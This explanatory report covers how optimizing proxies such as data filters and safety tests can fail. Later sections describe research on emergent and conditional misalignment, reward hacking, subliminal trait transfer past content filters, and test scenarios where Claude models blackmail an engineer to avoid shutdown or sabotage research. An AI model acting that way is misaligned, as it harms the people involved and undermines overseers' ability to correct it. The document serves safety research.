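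Many of these reversals are harmless, so the paper defines a tolerant version that counts a reversal only if each score prefers its own favourite by more than a set margin. A forecast that is accurate to within ε everywhere can never produce a reversal with a margin of ε, because the two preferences would add up to more than 2ε, and two errors of at most ε cannot account for that. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that a reversed pair doesn't show whether the option an optimizer ends up with is good or bad, because the optimizer may never choose either option in the pair.

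### Why a good average is not enough

A curator will usually check a proxy on a sample of datasets and report how well P and F agree. Imagine a large pool in which 1% of the datasets resemble C. For the rest, P equals F exactly, with values spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.80. The average error is 0.0055 and the correlation between P and F is 0.95, which would look excellent in a validation report. The curator draws some datasets at random from the pool and keeps the one with the lowest P:

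| Datasets tried | Chance that one resembles C | Average P of the choice | Average F of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.05 | 0.60 |

P improves with each row of the table. F is lowest when the curator tries about 12 datasets, and after 500 tries F is worse than for a dataset picked blindly. The search finds the rare bad datasets because P is lowest for them.

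The same thing can happen when a system generates n answers and returns the one that a proxy scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) recounts that the proxy scores the chosen answer above a random one with probability n/(n + 1), while the loss in true quality compared with the best policy can grow in proportion to √n. That loss also scales with the proxy's typical error, so a smaller error only raises the n at which the loss becomes serious.

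Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure how common this pattern is. They generated small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states, gave each a true reward, and made proxies by blending that reward with a second random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. The figure depends on how they made the proxies, so it can't be used as a rate for real systems.

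Their explanation is geometric. The achievable behaviours form a solid with flat faces and corners, and optimization moves toward the corner that scores best on the proxy. If the angle between the two rewards is small, the same corner is best for both. Past a critical angle, the proxy has a different best corner, and the agent's behaviour jumps to it. The curator's jump from B to C is similar.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which an agent that maximizes a proxy with full knowledge of the environment does worse than one that acts without any information about the environment or the goal. This happens when the proxy carries too little information, measured in bits, about the true reward. An agent of limited ability can still do valuable things with the same proxy. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot with an untrained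 controller falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary score might rearrange the world.

The pool has the same ordering, with random choice at 0.50, a short search at 0.29 and an exhaustive search at 0.60. This ordering depends largely on the assumption that choosing at random is fairly safe. If most datasets in the pool were dangerous, a curator would have little reason to prefer a random one, and even a poor proxy might help.

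### When every model gets a perfect score

Dataset C has a misleadingly good score, but a proxy can also fail by giving every model the same score. In the two-weight example, when the test input was another (1, 1), P was zero for every model that fit the training data perfectly, whatever the model's output on (1, 0). Better optimization cannot help, because P already has its best possible value.

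The curator's exposure on dataset x is the worst result that the training data and the test together leave open:

exposure(x) = the highest F(θ) among models θ in S(x) with P(θ) ≤ τ,

where τ is the pass mark. This is the pessimistic value from earlier, restricted to models that the curator would accept. With both weights between 0 and 1, the exposure in the example is 1, and without those limits it is infinite.

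A slightly different test changes this. Suppose the test input is (1, a) with target 1, where a is below 1. On the line of perfect fits the model's error is (1 − a)(1 − w1), so P = (1 − a)² F, and any model that passes has an F of at most

τ / (1 − a)².

With a = 0, the test measures F directly. With a = 0.9, a pass mark of 0.001 allows an F of 0.1, a hundred times the pass mark. With a = 0.99, it allows an F of 10. As the test input approaches (1, 1), the curator needs a stricter pass mark to get the same protection, and at (1, 1) no pass mark gives any protection.

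Exposure describes what could happen, which may be far worse than what actually happens. If the curator knows that training from (0, 0) returns (½, ½), they can use that model's F of ¼ instead of the exposure. Without knowing φ, they can reduce the exposure by choosing data that shrink S(x) or a test that more of the bad models fail.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) formalizes it by writing the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. Higher values of M and G are better. For a curator who predicts the learner correctly, M is −P, G is −F, and ξ is F − P, the amount by which the proxy understates F. Optimization means keeping only the options with the highest M, and the theorems describe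 what happens to G as that selection becomes stricter.

Whether optimizing a safety proxy makes a model less safe depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare much faster in a normal distribution than in a power law, where a few errors can be far larger than all the others.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. They call a case benign if the correlation between M and G among the selected options fades to zero but G still rises to its maximum. It is weak if G stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if G sinks to its minimum. The main results from both papers are these:

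| Goal G | Error ξ | Independent? | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Yes | The correlation fades very slowly |
| Normal | Normal, with less variance than G | Not necessarily | G keeps rising (benign) |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Yes | G levels off below its maximum |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Yes | G rises, then falls back to its original average |
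| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Yes | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Yes | The correlation turns negative |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when G is low | No | G falls to its minimum (strong) |
| Exponential, unbounded below | Power law, thickest tail when G is worst | No | G falls without limit |

For El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a negative correlation among the top options is enough to count as strong, so the fourth row is strong by their definition but weak by the later one.

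In the fourth row, errors have a much thicker tail than the goal, so an extremely high measure is almost always due to an extreme error. If the error is independent of the goal, choosing the largest error amounts to choosing at random, and G returns to its average. Selection does worse than random only when large errors occur together with bad outcomes, as they do in the last two rows and in the pool with datasets like C.

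This dependence can make a thinner tail worse, whereas with independent errors a thicker tail is worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's exponential example, with errors on a standard scale, G shrinks roughly as 1/m^(b−1) when the measure must exceed m. A larger b means a thinner tail. For m = 10, that gives about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.001 if b is 4. With the thinner tail, an error large enough to reach the threshold is a stronger sign that G was low.

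El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for how strictly a curator can select at a given correlation ρ. When the error has a thick tail, keeping less than a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options may backfire. By their calculation, the strictest selection that a correlation of 0.9 supports is the top 49%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14% under the thick-tailed rule, but one in 50 billion under their rough condition for normal errors. A curator can therefore tell little from the correlation alone about how hard it is safe to optimize.

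They illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender system whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The best setting achieved a true satisfaction score of 56,539, but the setting that did best on the designers' measure achieved only 986. Milder failures also occur in practice. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic search over prompts raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

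A curator has finitely many datasets and often a bounded F, so the infinite tails are an idealization. In practice, the curator needs to know how F behaves on the datasets that P scores highest, and ordinary validation data are least informative about those. Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance and should therefore accept a limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. Their case that the breaking point cannot be located is stronger than their case for the limit. They also treat the strong case as the plausible default, but the theorems only show which assumptions lead to it, and nobody has measured how often real proxies satisfy those assumptions.

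### Testing against many requirements

One response to an imperfect proxy is to use many proxies. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a framework called Aligned-PAC, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. Each proxy in the framework is a separate requirement that consists of a loss, a distribution of examples to measure it on, and the highest acceptable average loss. The aim is a model that violates as few requirements as possible across a large population of them, most of which it did not train on.

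The pass marks prevent a model from making up for failure on one requirement by doing better on another. A self-driving model that imitates human drivers can lower its average loss by better predicting its exact position on wide, empty roads, even while it gets worse at rare hazards. If hazards and ordinary driving have separate requirements, further gains on empty roads no longer count once the model has met the one for ordinary driving.

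Suppose a model is trained and fixed, and testers can draw fresh requirements at random from the population. Most simply, testers can certify the model by accepting it only if it passes every test. A violation is serious if the model's average loss exceeds the pass mark by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 120 fresh requirements and 35 examples for each, a model that seriously violates more than 5% of the requirements in the population has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. Lowering the threshold for violated requirements from 5% to 1% of the population takes 600 fresh requirements.

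Estimating how much worse the model does on the population than on its training requirements takes more data. A simple method needs 3,506 fresh requirements to estimate this gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, when each violation is measured as the square of the excess loss. A better method needs fewer, but the number still grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. Provably, no method can avoid this growth in the worst case.

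These numbers apply to a model chosen before the testers draw the requirements, but a curator usually wants to compare many models and keep the best. If the curator trains 1,000 models first and then tests them all on the same fresh requirements, dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the models raises the number of requirements needed from 120 to 397. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. The calculation no longer holds if the curator uses the results to revise the data and then tests again on the same requirements.

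Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a realistic model must train on to do well on unseen ones. They give a training method, proxy-boosting, which repeatedly trains a model and then gives more weight to the requirements it violates. This produces a collection of models, and one is picked at random for each use. If a single model could meet all the requirements with room to spare, and each round of training comes close enough to the best achievable weighted loss, the collection meets every training requirement on average. The guarantee doesn't extend to unseen requirements, and achieving it can take a lot of computation. For 120 requirements and a net margin of 0.1, the theorem requires about 25,000 rounds, each of which trains a new model.

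The framework also has the same problem as the test on (1, 1). If every requirement in the population uses inputs whose two features are equal, all the perfect fits in the two-weight example pass every test. The certificate is then correct about the population but doesn't cover (1, 0). Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that someone still has to build a population that represents what people want, and that a population with many near-duplicates may leave out important aspects. They suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements, although it might miss the same things as the model under test.

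### When a wrong prediction helps

The 2ε guarantee improves as the curator predicts the learner more accurately, but the actual result may not. Suppose the curator with datasets A, B and C wrongly expects training on C to give a P of 0.25. The curator then picks B and gets an F of 0.22 instead of 0.60, because the mistake about the learner happens to offset the proxy's error.

More surprisingly, a wrong prediction can help a leader whose objective is exactly right. Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025), in *When the Correct Model Fails*, study Stackelberg games that unfold over several steps. In one example the leader announces five moves, the follower responds to the whole plan, and after three moves the leader makes a new plan for the rest. The table compares a leader who knows how the follower responds with one who has the wrong model throughout:

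| Leader's model of the follower | Cost before the new plan | Cost after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1443.2 | 50.7 | 1493.9 |
| Wrong | 1227.7 | 162.9 | 1390.6 |

The leader with the correct model accepts high early losses as part of a plan that is optimal over all five moves, and then abandons that plan. With the wrong model, the leader has lower early losses, which more than makes up for the high losses at the end. If the leader kept to the original plan, no wrong model could do better than the correct one.

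In a second example, which involves no change of mind, the leader's rule for each step must be the best one given the rules for later steps, but the resulting strategy need not be the best overall. The leader's cost is 347.2 with the correct model and 299.4 with a wrong one that happens to lead to a better strategy.

A curator who chooses a dataset once, knows F and predicts φ correctly can't gain from a wrong prediction, because V̂ then equals V. Curators who revise the data during training are more like the leader who changes plans, but these examples don't give even them a reason to prefer a bad prediction. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues also ran sets of 1,000 simulations in which the leader tries to keep to a planned path while avoiding the follower, which may track the leader, ignore it or avoid it. Wrong models of the follower occasionally gave the best result, but on average the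 correct model came closest to the best result and the wrong ones did much worse.

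## What do language models learn beyond the chosen lesson?

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users never asked for security flaws, and the answers never mentioned them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour in a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data.

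How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code cannot be the whole cause. The researchers hypothesized that a stated teaching purpose provides a reason for the insecure code other than malice.

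The examples don't determine the scope of the lesson, which is a problem for the curator. They fit both a model that writes insecure code only when someone asks for code and a model that is harmful everywhere, but these two models have very different values of F.

### Narrow and general solutions

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why training reaches the general solution. In a pre-registered survey, experts had failed to predict emergent misalignment.

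One of the experiments fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When good advice on other topics was mixed in, general misalignment still appeared with bad medical advice making up only a sixth of the data. It disappeared at a dilution of one to twelve, but by then the model had also mostly failed to learn the medical behavior, giving bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

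A penalty worked better. Training minimized

L(θ) + β × D(θ),

where L is the loss on the bad medical advice and D is the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one on other topics. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, here the two models' probabilities for the next piece of text, and it is zero if they are identical. With a large enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, and training can find it if the objective includes a term that asks for it.

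The researchers then compared the narrow and general solutions across three kinds of fine-tuning, ranging from a single vector added to the model's internal activations to larger adapters (extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed). The general solution achieved a lower loss on the medical examples with a smaller change to the model. It was also more stable, since adding noise to the fine-tuned weights raised its loss more slowly. When the researchers removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it became generally misaligned.

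That last result shows that this case differs from the ties in the two-weight example. Suppose the first input now marks a medical question, the second marks any question at all, and an output of 1 means bad advice. The training example is still (1, 1) with target 1, so (1, 0) is the narrow solution and (0, 1) the general one. A penalty of βw2² on bad advice elsewhere leads training to (1, 0). If the curator then removes the penalty, the weights stay there, because (1, 0) already fits the example perfectly. The language model, however, moved away from its narrow solution when the penalty was removed. That solution was apparently not even a stationary point of the training loss, so a better seed or starting point would not have been enough to keep the model there.

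Both models can give bad medical advice. One proposal for why the general solution would fit medical examples better is that a narrow model needs a kind of gate to recognize medical questions, and the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, even rare ones. Suppose a general model gives every training answer a probability of 0.50, for an average loss of 0.69. A narrow model gives 0.52 to 98% of the answers, but its gate fails on the other 2%, where the probability drops to 0.001. The narrow model's average probability is higher, but so is its average loss, at 0.78.

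The weak point of this proposal is that language models easily recognize medical questions, and a gate could treat doubtful cases as medical. Another possibility is that a change in overall character is easier to learn than a conditional rule. The experiments show that the general solution is less demanding, but they don't establish why.

The researchers also found that a clean test result can hide misalignment. Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made. These models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show in their answers. Models trained with a stronger penalty stayed narrow under the same scaling. A proxy that counts bad answers can't distinguish the two kinds of model before scaling, because both get a perfect score.

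### Looking for a better minimum

The narrow solution had a higher training loss, but some other solution might be narrow and fit the data at least as well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by varying how the step size changed during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on other topics.

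The largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but it shrank as they added questions and was only about 2 points on a set of 320. Most of the apparent advantage was noise. Across the runs, models that fit the financial advice better tended to behave worse elsewhere.

The search was fairly small, covering one model and one dataset and varying only the learning schedule. Some schedules' loss curves ended close together, so the runs may all have reached the same minimum. Zhang and colleagues allow for this possibility, and also for the possibility that there are several minima with the same problem. In either case, a standard training setting doesn't help the curator.

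They also fine-tuned on real chemistry answers from the website Stack Exchange, to check whether the effect depended on text written by other models. The most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment. The most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree, which suggests that some of the damage comes from narrow fine-tuning itself. This may be the loss of safety training, known as catastrophic forgetting, that SEAL is designed to prevent.

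### A persona, or similarity to the data?

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why fine-tuning on insecure code leads a model to praise dictators, which forgetting alone does not explain. On the inference account, a harmful answer is evidence about what kind of author would write it. The model already represents kinds of author in a way that applies to every topic, so fine-tuning on one topic shifts its behaviour on all of them. On the accumulation account, fine-tuning changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour.

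To test this, Nadaf looked for such a representation in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing a reckless speaker and once after an instruction describing a cautious one. Since the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal activations reflected the described speaker. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and found four small subspaces, or sets of directions, that overlapped more than 600 times as much as random ones would.

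Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing this persona subspace from its activations at every step. In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning at all:

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning without the persona subspace | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning without a random subspace of equal size | 27.5% |
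| Original model plus the persona subspace, at the highest dose within the planned range | 45.4% |

This is good evidence that a structure already in the model can carry broad misalignment. But the procedure does not produce a model with only the narrow behaviour, because that behaviour also fell, from 90% to zero. It may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. When the subspace was removed only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so either the finished model has other routes to the same behaviour or the later removal is less effective.

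Nadaf's own models also did not show the original contrast in their answers. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measurement, the effect of the first training step on the probabilities of misaligned answers, and it was small.

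In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) look to the training data to explain harmful answers, and reject the idea of an evil persona. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They calculated these correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer of the model gave the best result, so the answer to a single prompt is harder to predict.

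The format of the data mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. This would help explain why insecure code has often had a weaker effect than bad medical advice, since most test questions look more like requests for advice.

### Where the explanations conflict

Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop the same internal direction for general misalignment. Li and colleagues found this only among datasets with similar formats. In one model family, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, while those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but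 removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%.

Some of this conflict is about scope. Nadaf also found a strongly shared direction in three fine-tuned models, but all three had learned from advice, on medicine, finance and sports, so Li and colleagues would expect them to agree. The results on code are harder to reconcile. Nadaf's persona subspace includes code, but that result comes from a model before fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues compared models afterwards. Removing Nadaf's subspace while fine-tuning on insecure code would test more directly whether advice and code work through the same structure.

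Li and colleagues' case against personas is weaker than their case for similarity. They argue that if fine-tuning simply installed an evil persona, the model should behave like one instructed to be evil. With that instruction, harmfulness had almost no correlation with distance on average across the four models, but the correlation varied widely between them. For Olmo, it was −0.66 with an evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning.

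Distance predicts where bad behaviour will appear but not what form it will take. In particular, it does not explain why training on flawed code should lead to extreme political opinions, which the persona account does. The result of the teaching control is also hard to explain by distance. Those requests are still about code, so they are presumably about as far from ordinary conversation as the originals, yet the resulting models behaved differently in the original tests. The accounts may well explain different things, with the persona determining what spreads and similarity determining where it appears.

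Researchers disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once and protect them from relapse, but much of this depended on response length. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Nadaf replies that the mismatch was in the good examples written for that experiment, so it casts more doubt on the apparent cure than on the misalignment. But Nadaf also cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment largely failed to reproduce across openly available models. A curator should not assume that every narrow flaw in a dataset will spread, or that the rate in one model applies to another.

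### Can a curator forecast the spread?

A curator could use a rule that predicts how far a behaviour will spread beyond the topic it was trained on, even without agreement on why it spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from several families on unsafe or excessively flattering advice about one topic, then measured the same behaviour on other topics. They varied settings including the amount of data, the length of training and the step size.

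If p_in is the rate of the behaviour on the training topic and p_out is the rate on another topic, the results lay close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. If a is −1 and b is 0.6, a model that shows the behaviour on 50% of questions about the training topic will show it on 16% of questions about the other topic. At 84% on the training topic, the rate on the other topic is 34%, and at 98% it is 58%.

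Ordinary training choices mostly move a model along this line. In the example, training less could reduce the spread from 34% to 16%, but only by reducing the intended behaviour from 84% to 50%. Standard ways of limiting how much a model changes, such as penalties on large weights, hardly affected the slope.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour spread less when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. From medical advice to home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37 instead of 0.63. The slope was lower in 48 of 50 comparisons across models and topics. Flattery, however, spread almost fully whichever layers they trained.

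The forecasts are useful, but their accuracy varies. To test them, the researchers fitted the line to all the models but one and predicted the results for the one left out. The typical prediction explained 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. The curator also needs to know a and b, which depend on the pair of topics. The only way to estimate them is to measure the behaviour on the second topic in earlier models. The line can therefore save some testing on topics the curator already worries about, but the curator can't use it to foresee problems on a topic that nobody has measured.

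### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

A test can miss misalignment if its questions don't resemble the harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching version of the insecure-code dataset. On the ordinary test questions, the models gave almost no misaligned answers, as in 2025. When the researchers wrapped the same questions in a message about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One model, asked about gender roles, replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wrapping. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%, so the 2025 control still holds fairly well for that model.

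They call this conditional misalignment, and they found it after two common attempts to repair or dilute bad data. One mixed insecure code with good chat answers. The other trained on insecure code first and on 10,000 good chat answers afterwards. The cue in both cases was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code:

| Model and training data | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with the cue |
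|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then good chat | Close to 0% | 0.4% |

The second repair clearly did much better than mixing, although it did not remove the problem altogether.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After training on this data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

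The response set helps explain why mixing works this way. A model that is harmful everywhere would fit the good chat answers badly, so adding them rules it out, but a model that is harmful only when it meets a cue from the bad examples can remain. The curator would like the remaining model to write insecure code and do nothing else wrong. When the cue is present, however, the model misbehaves as broadly as before, with harmful advice and deception on topics unrelated to code.

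A curator who knows which examples were harmful can build tests around them. One who has overlooked them is unlikely to guess that fishing matters. (Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training, can leave cues of its own.)

### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others found something similar in a much more realistic setting. Its models had learned reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its products. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Reward hacking means getting the score without doing the task properly, for instance by tricking the tests that check a program. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the models went on to misbehave in other ways too.

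The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chat. Misalignment disappeared from the chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions with software tools. At 70%, a model that misbehaved in 20% of cases before safety training would still misbehave in 14% afterward. A curator whose proxy consisted of chat questions would have concluded that the safety training had fully succeeded.

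Anthropic later traced a failure in its own models to the same kind of gap. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a model working with tools has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes chose the unethical option. The researchers considered whether training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, nearly all of which was chat without tools. They think that in other settings the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, where stories about AI often go badly.

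A small experiment supports this. The researchers added varied instructions and tool descriptions to their chat-based safety tasks, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools were useless for those requests, training on the modified tasks improved behaviour in the blackmail and similar scenarios faster than training on the plain chat tasks.

### Training on the test

The most direct fix for a bad test result is to train on cases like the test. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, using thousands of invented scenarios in which the assistant refuses the unethical option. They averaged the results over three tests, which offered the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

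| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right action lowered P surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Training on answers that also explained why the action was right lowered it far more. P fell from 22% to as little as 1%, but in both cases the results of separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour and so are closer to F, barely changed. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

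The advice conversations mentioned at the start did generalise. With less than a twenty-eighth of the data, they matched the best result on the tests, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. This depended on the quality of the answers, each of which Claude had rewritten to follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour on the tests was 19%, hardly better than with no extra data.

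Released models show the same contrast, though the comparison is less clean because they differ in many ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Few of these were related to blackmail, but together they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The reduction persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. One possible explanation is emergent misalignment in reverse, with good character spreading from a narrow set of examples. The researchers think the documents give the model a fuller picture of the character it should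 have, but they say they don't fully understand why the method works.

The audits are only a proxy for real-world misalignment, a limitation of automated evaluations that Anthropic acknowledges in another project, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. New failures have continued to appear. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers.

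Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour also does not protect it from every later lesson. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a smaller model a set of rules, with or without reasons, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking them. The models learned to break the rules, and the reasons made little difference. Those reasons derived every rule from American interests, which is very different from Claude's constitution, so a better set of reasons might protect a model better. But Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their own methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

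## Why can a trait survive the removal of its visible signs?

Developers now train language models on a lot of text that other models wrote. A curator who distrusts such text usually deletes every example that mentions or displays an unwanted trait. In the curator's game, this filter is a proxy that scores only the visible content of each example, while the learner also responds to statistical patterns that no reader would notice. A dataset can therefore pass the filter and still produce a model with the trait.

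### Lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025. They called it subliminal learning, meaning that a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that never mentions the trait. The teacher here is just the model that writes the data and, unlike the teacher in machine teaching, has no lesson to convey. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

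1. The teacher receives an instruction to love some animal, then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The student, usually a copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Code and mathematical reasoning also transmitted preferences. Teachers that became broadly misaligned through fine-tuning passed on their misalignment through numbers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

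The lists can carry a preference because the instruction slightly changes how likely the teacher is to write each number. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, under mild conditions and with unlimited unfiltered data, the instruction that produced the teacher's answers predicts them better than any other instruction. Such data therefore identify the instruction, even though nobody could tell what it was by reading the lists.

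### A theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect. It assumes that the teacher and student start from the same parameters, that the teacher acquires its trait in one small gradient step, and that the student then takes one small gradient step to imitate the teacher's outputs. Whatever inputs the student trains on, this step cannot move it away from the teacher, as measured by the loss the teacher was minimizing.

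Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives algebra that shows why. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let J be the table of numbers that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimizes squared error with step size η, its step is ηJᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change gives

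Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

The right side is a squared length times a positive number, so it is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect its outputs on the chosen inputs. Otherwise the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, which is downhill on the teacher's loss. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that the same J appears twice because the two models share a starting point.

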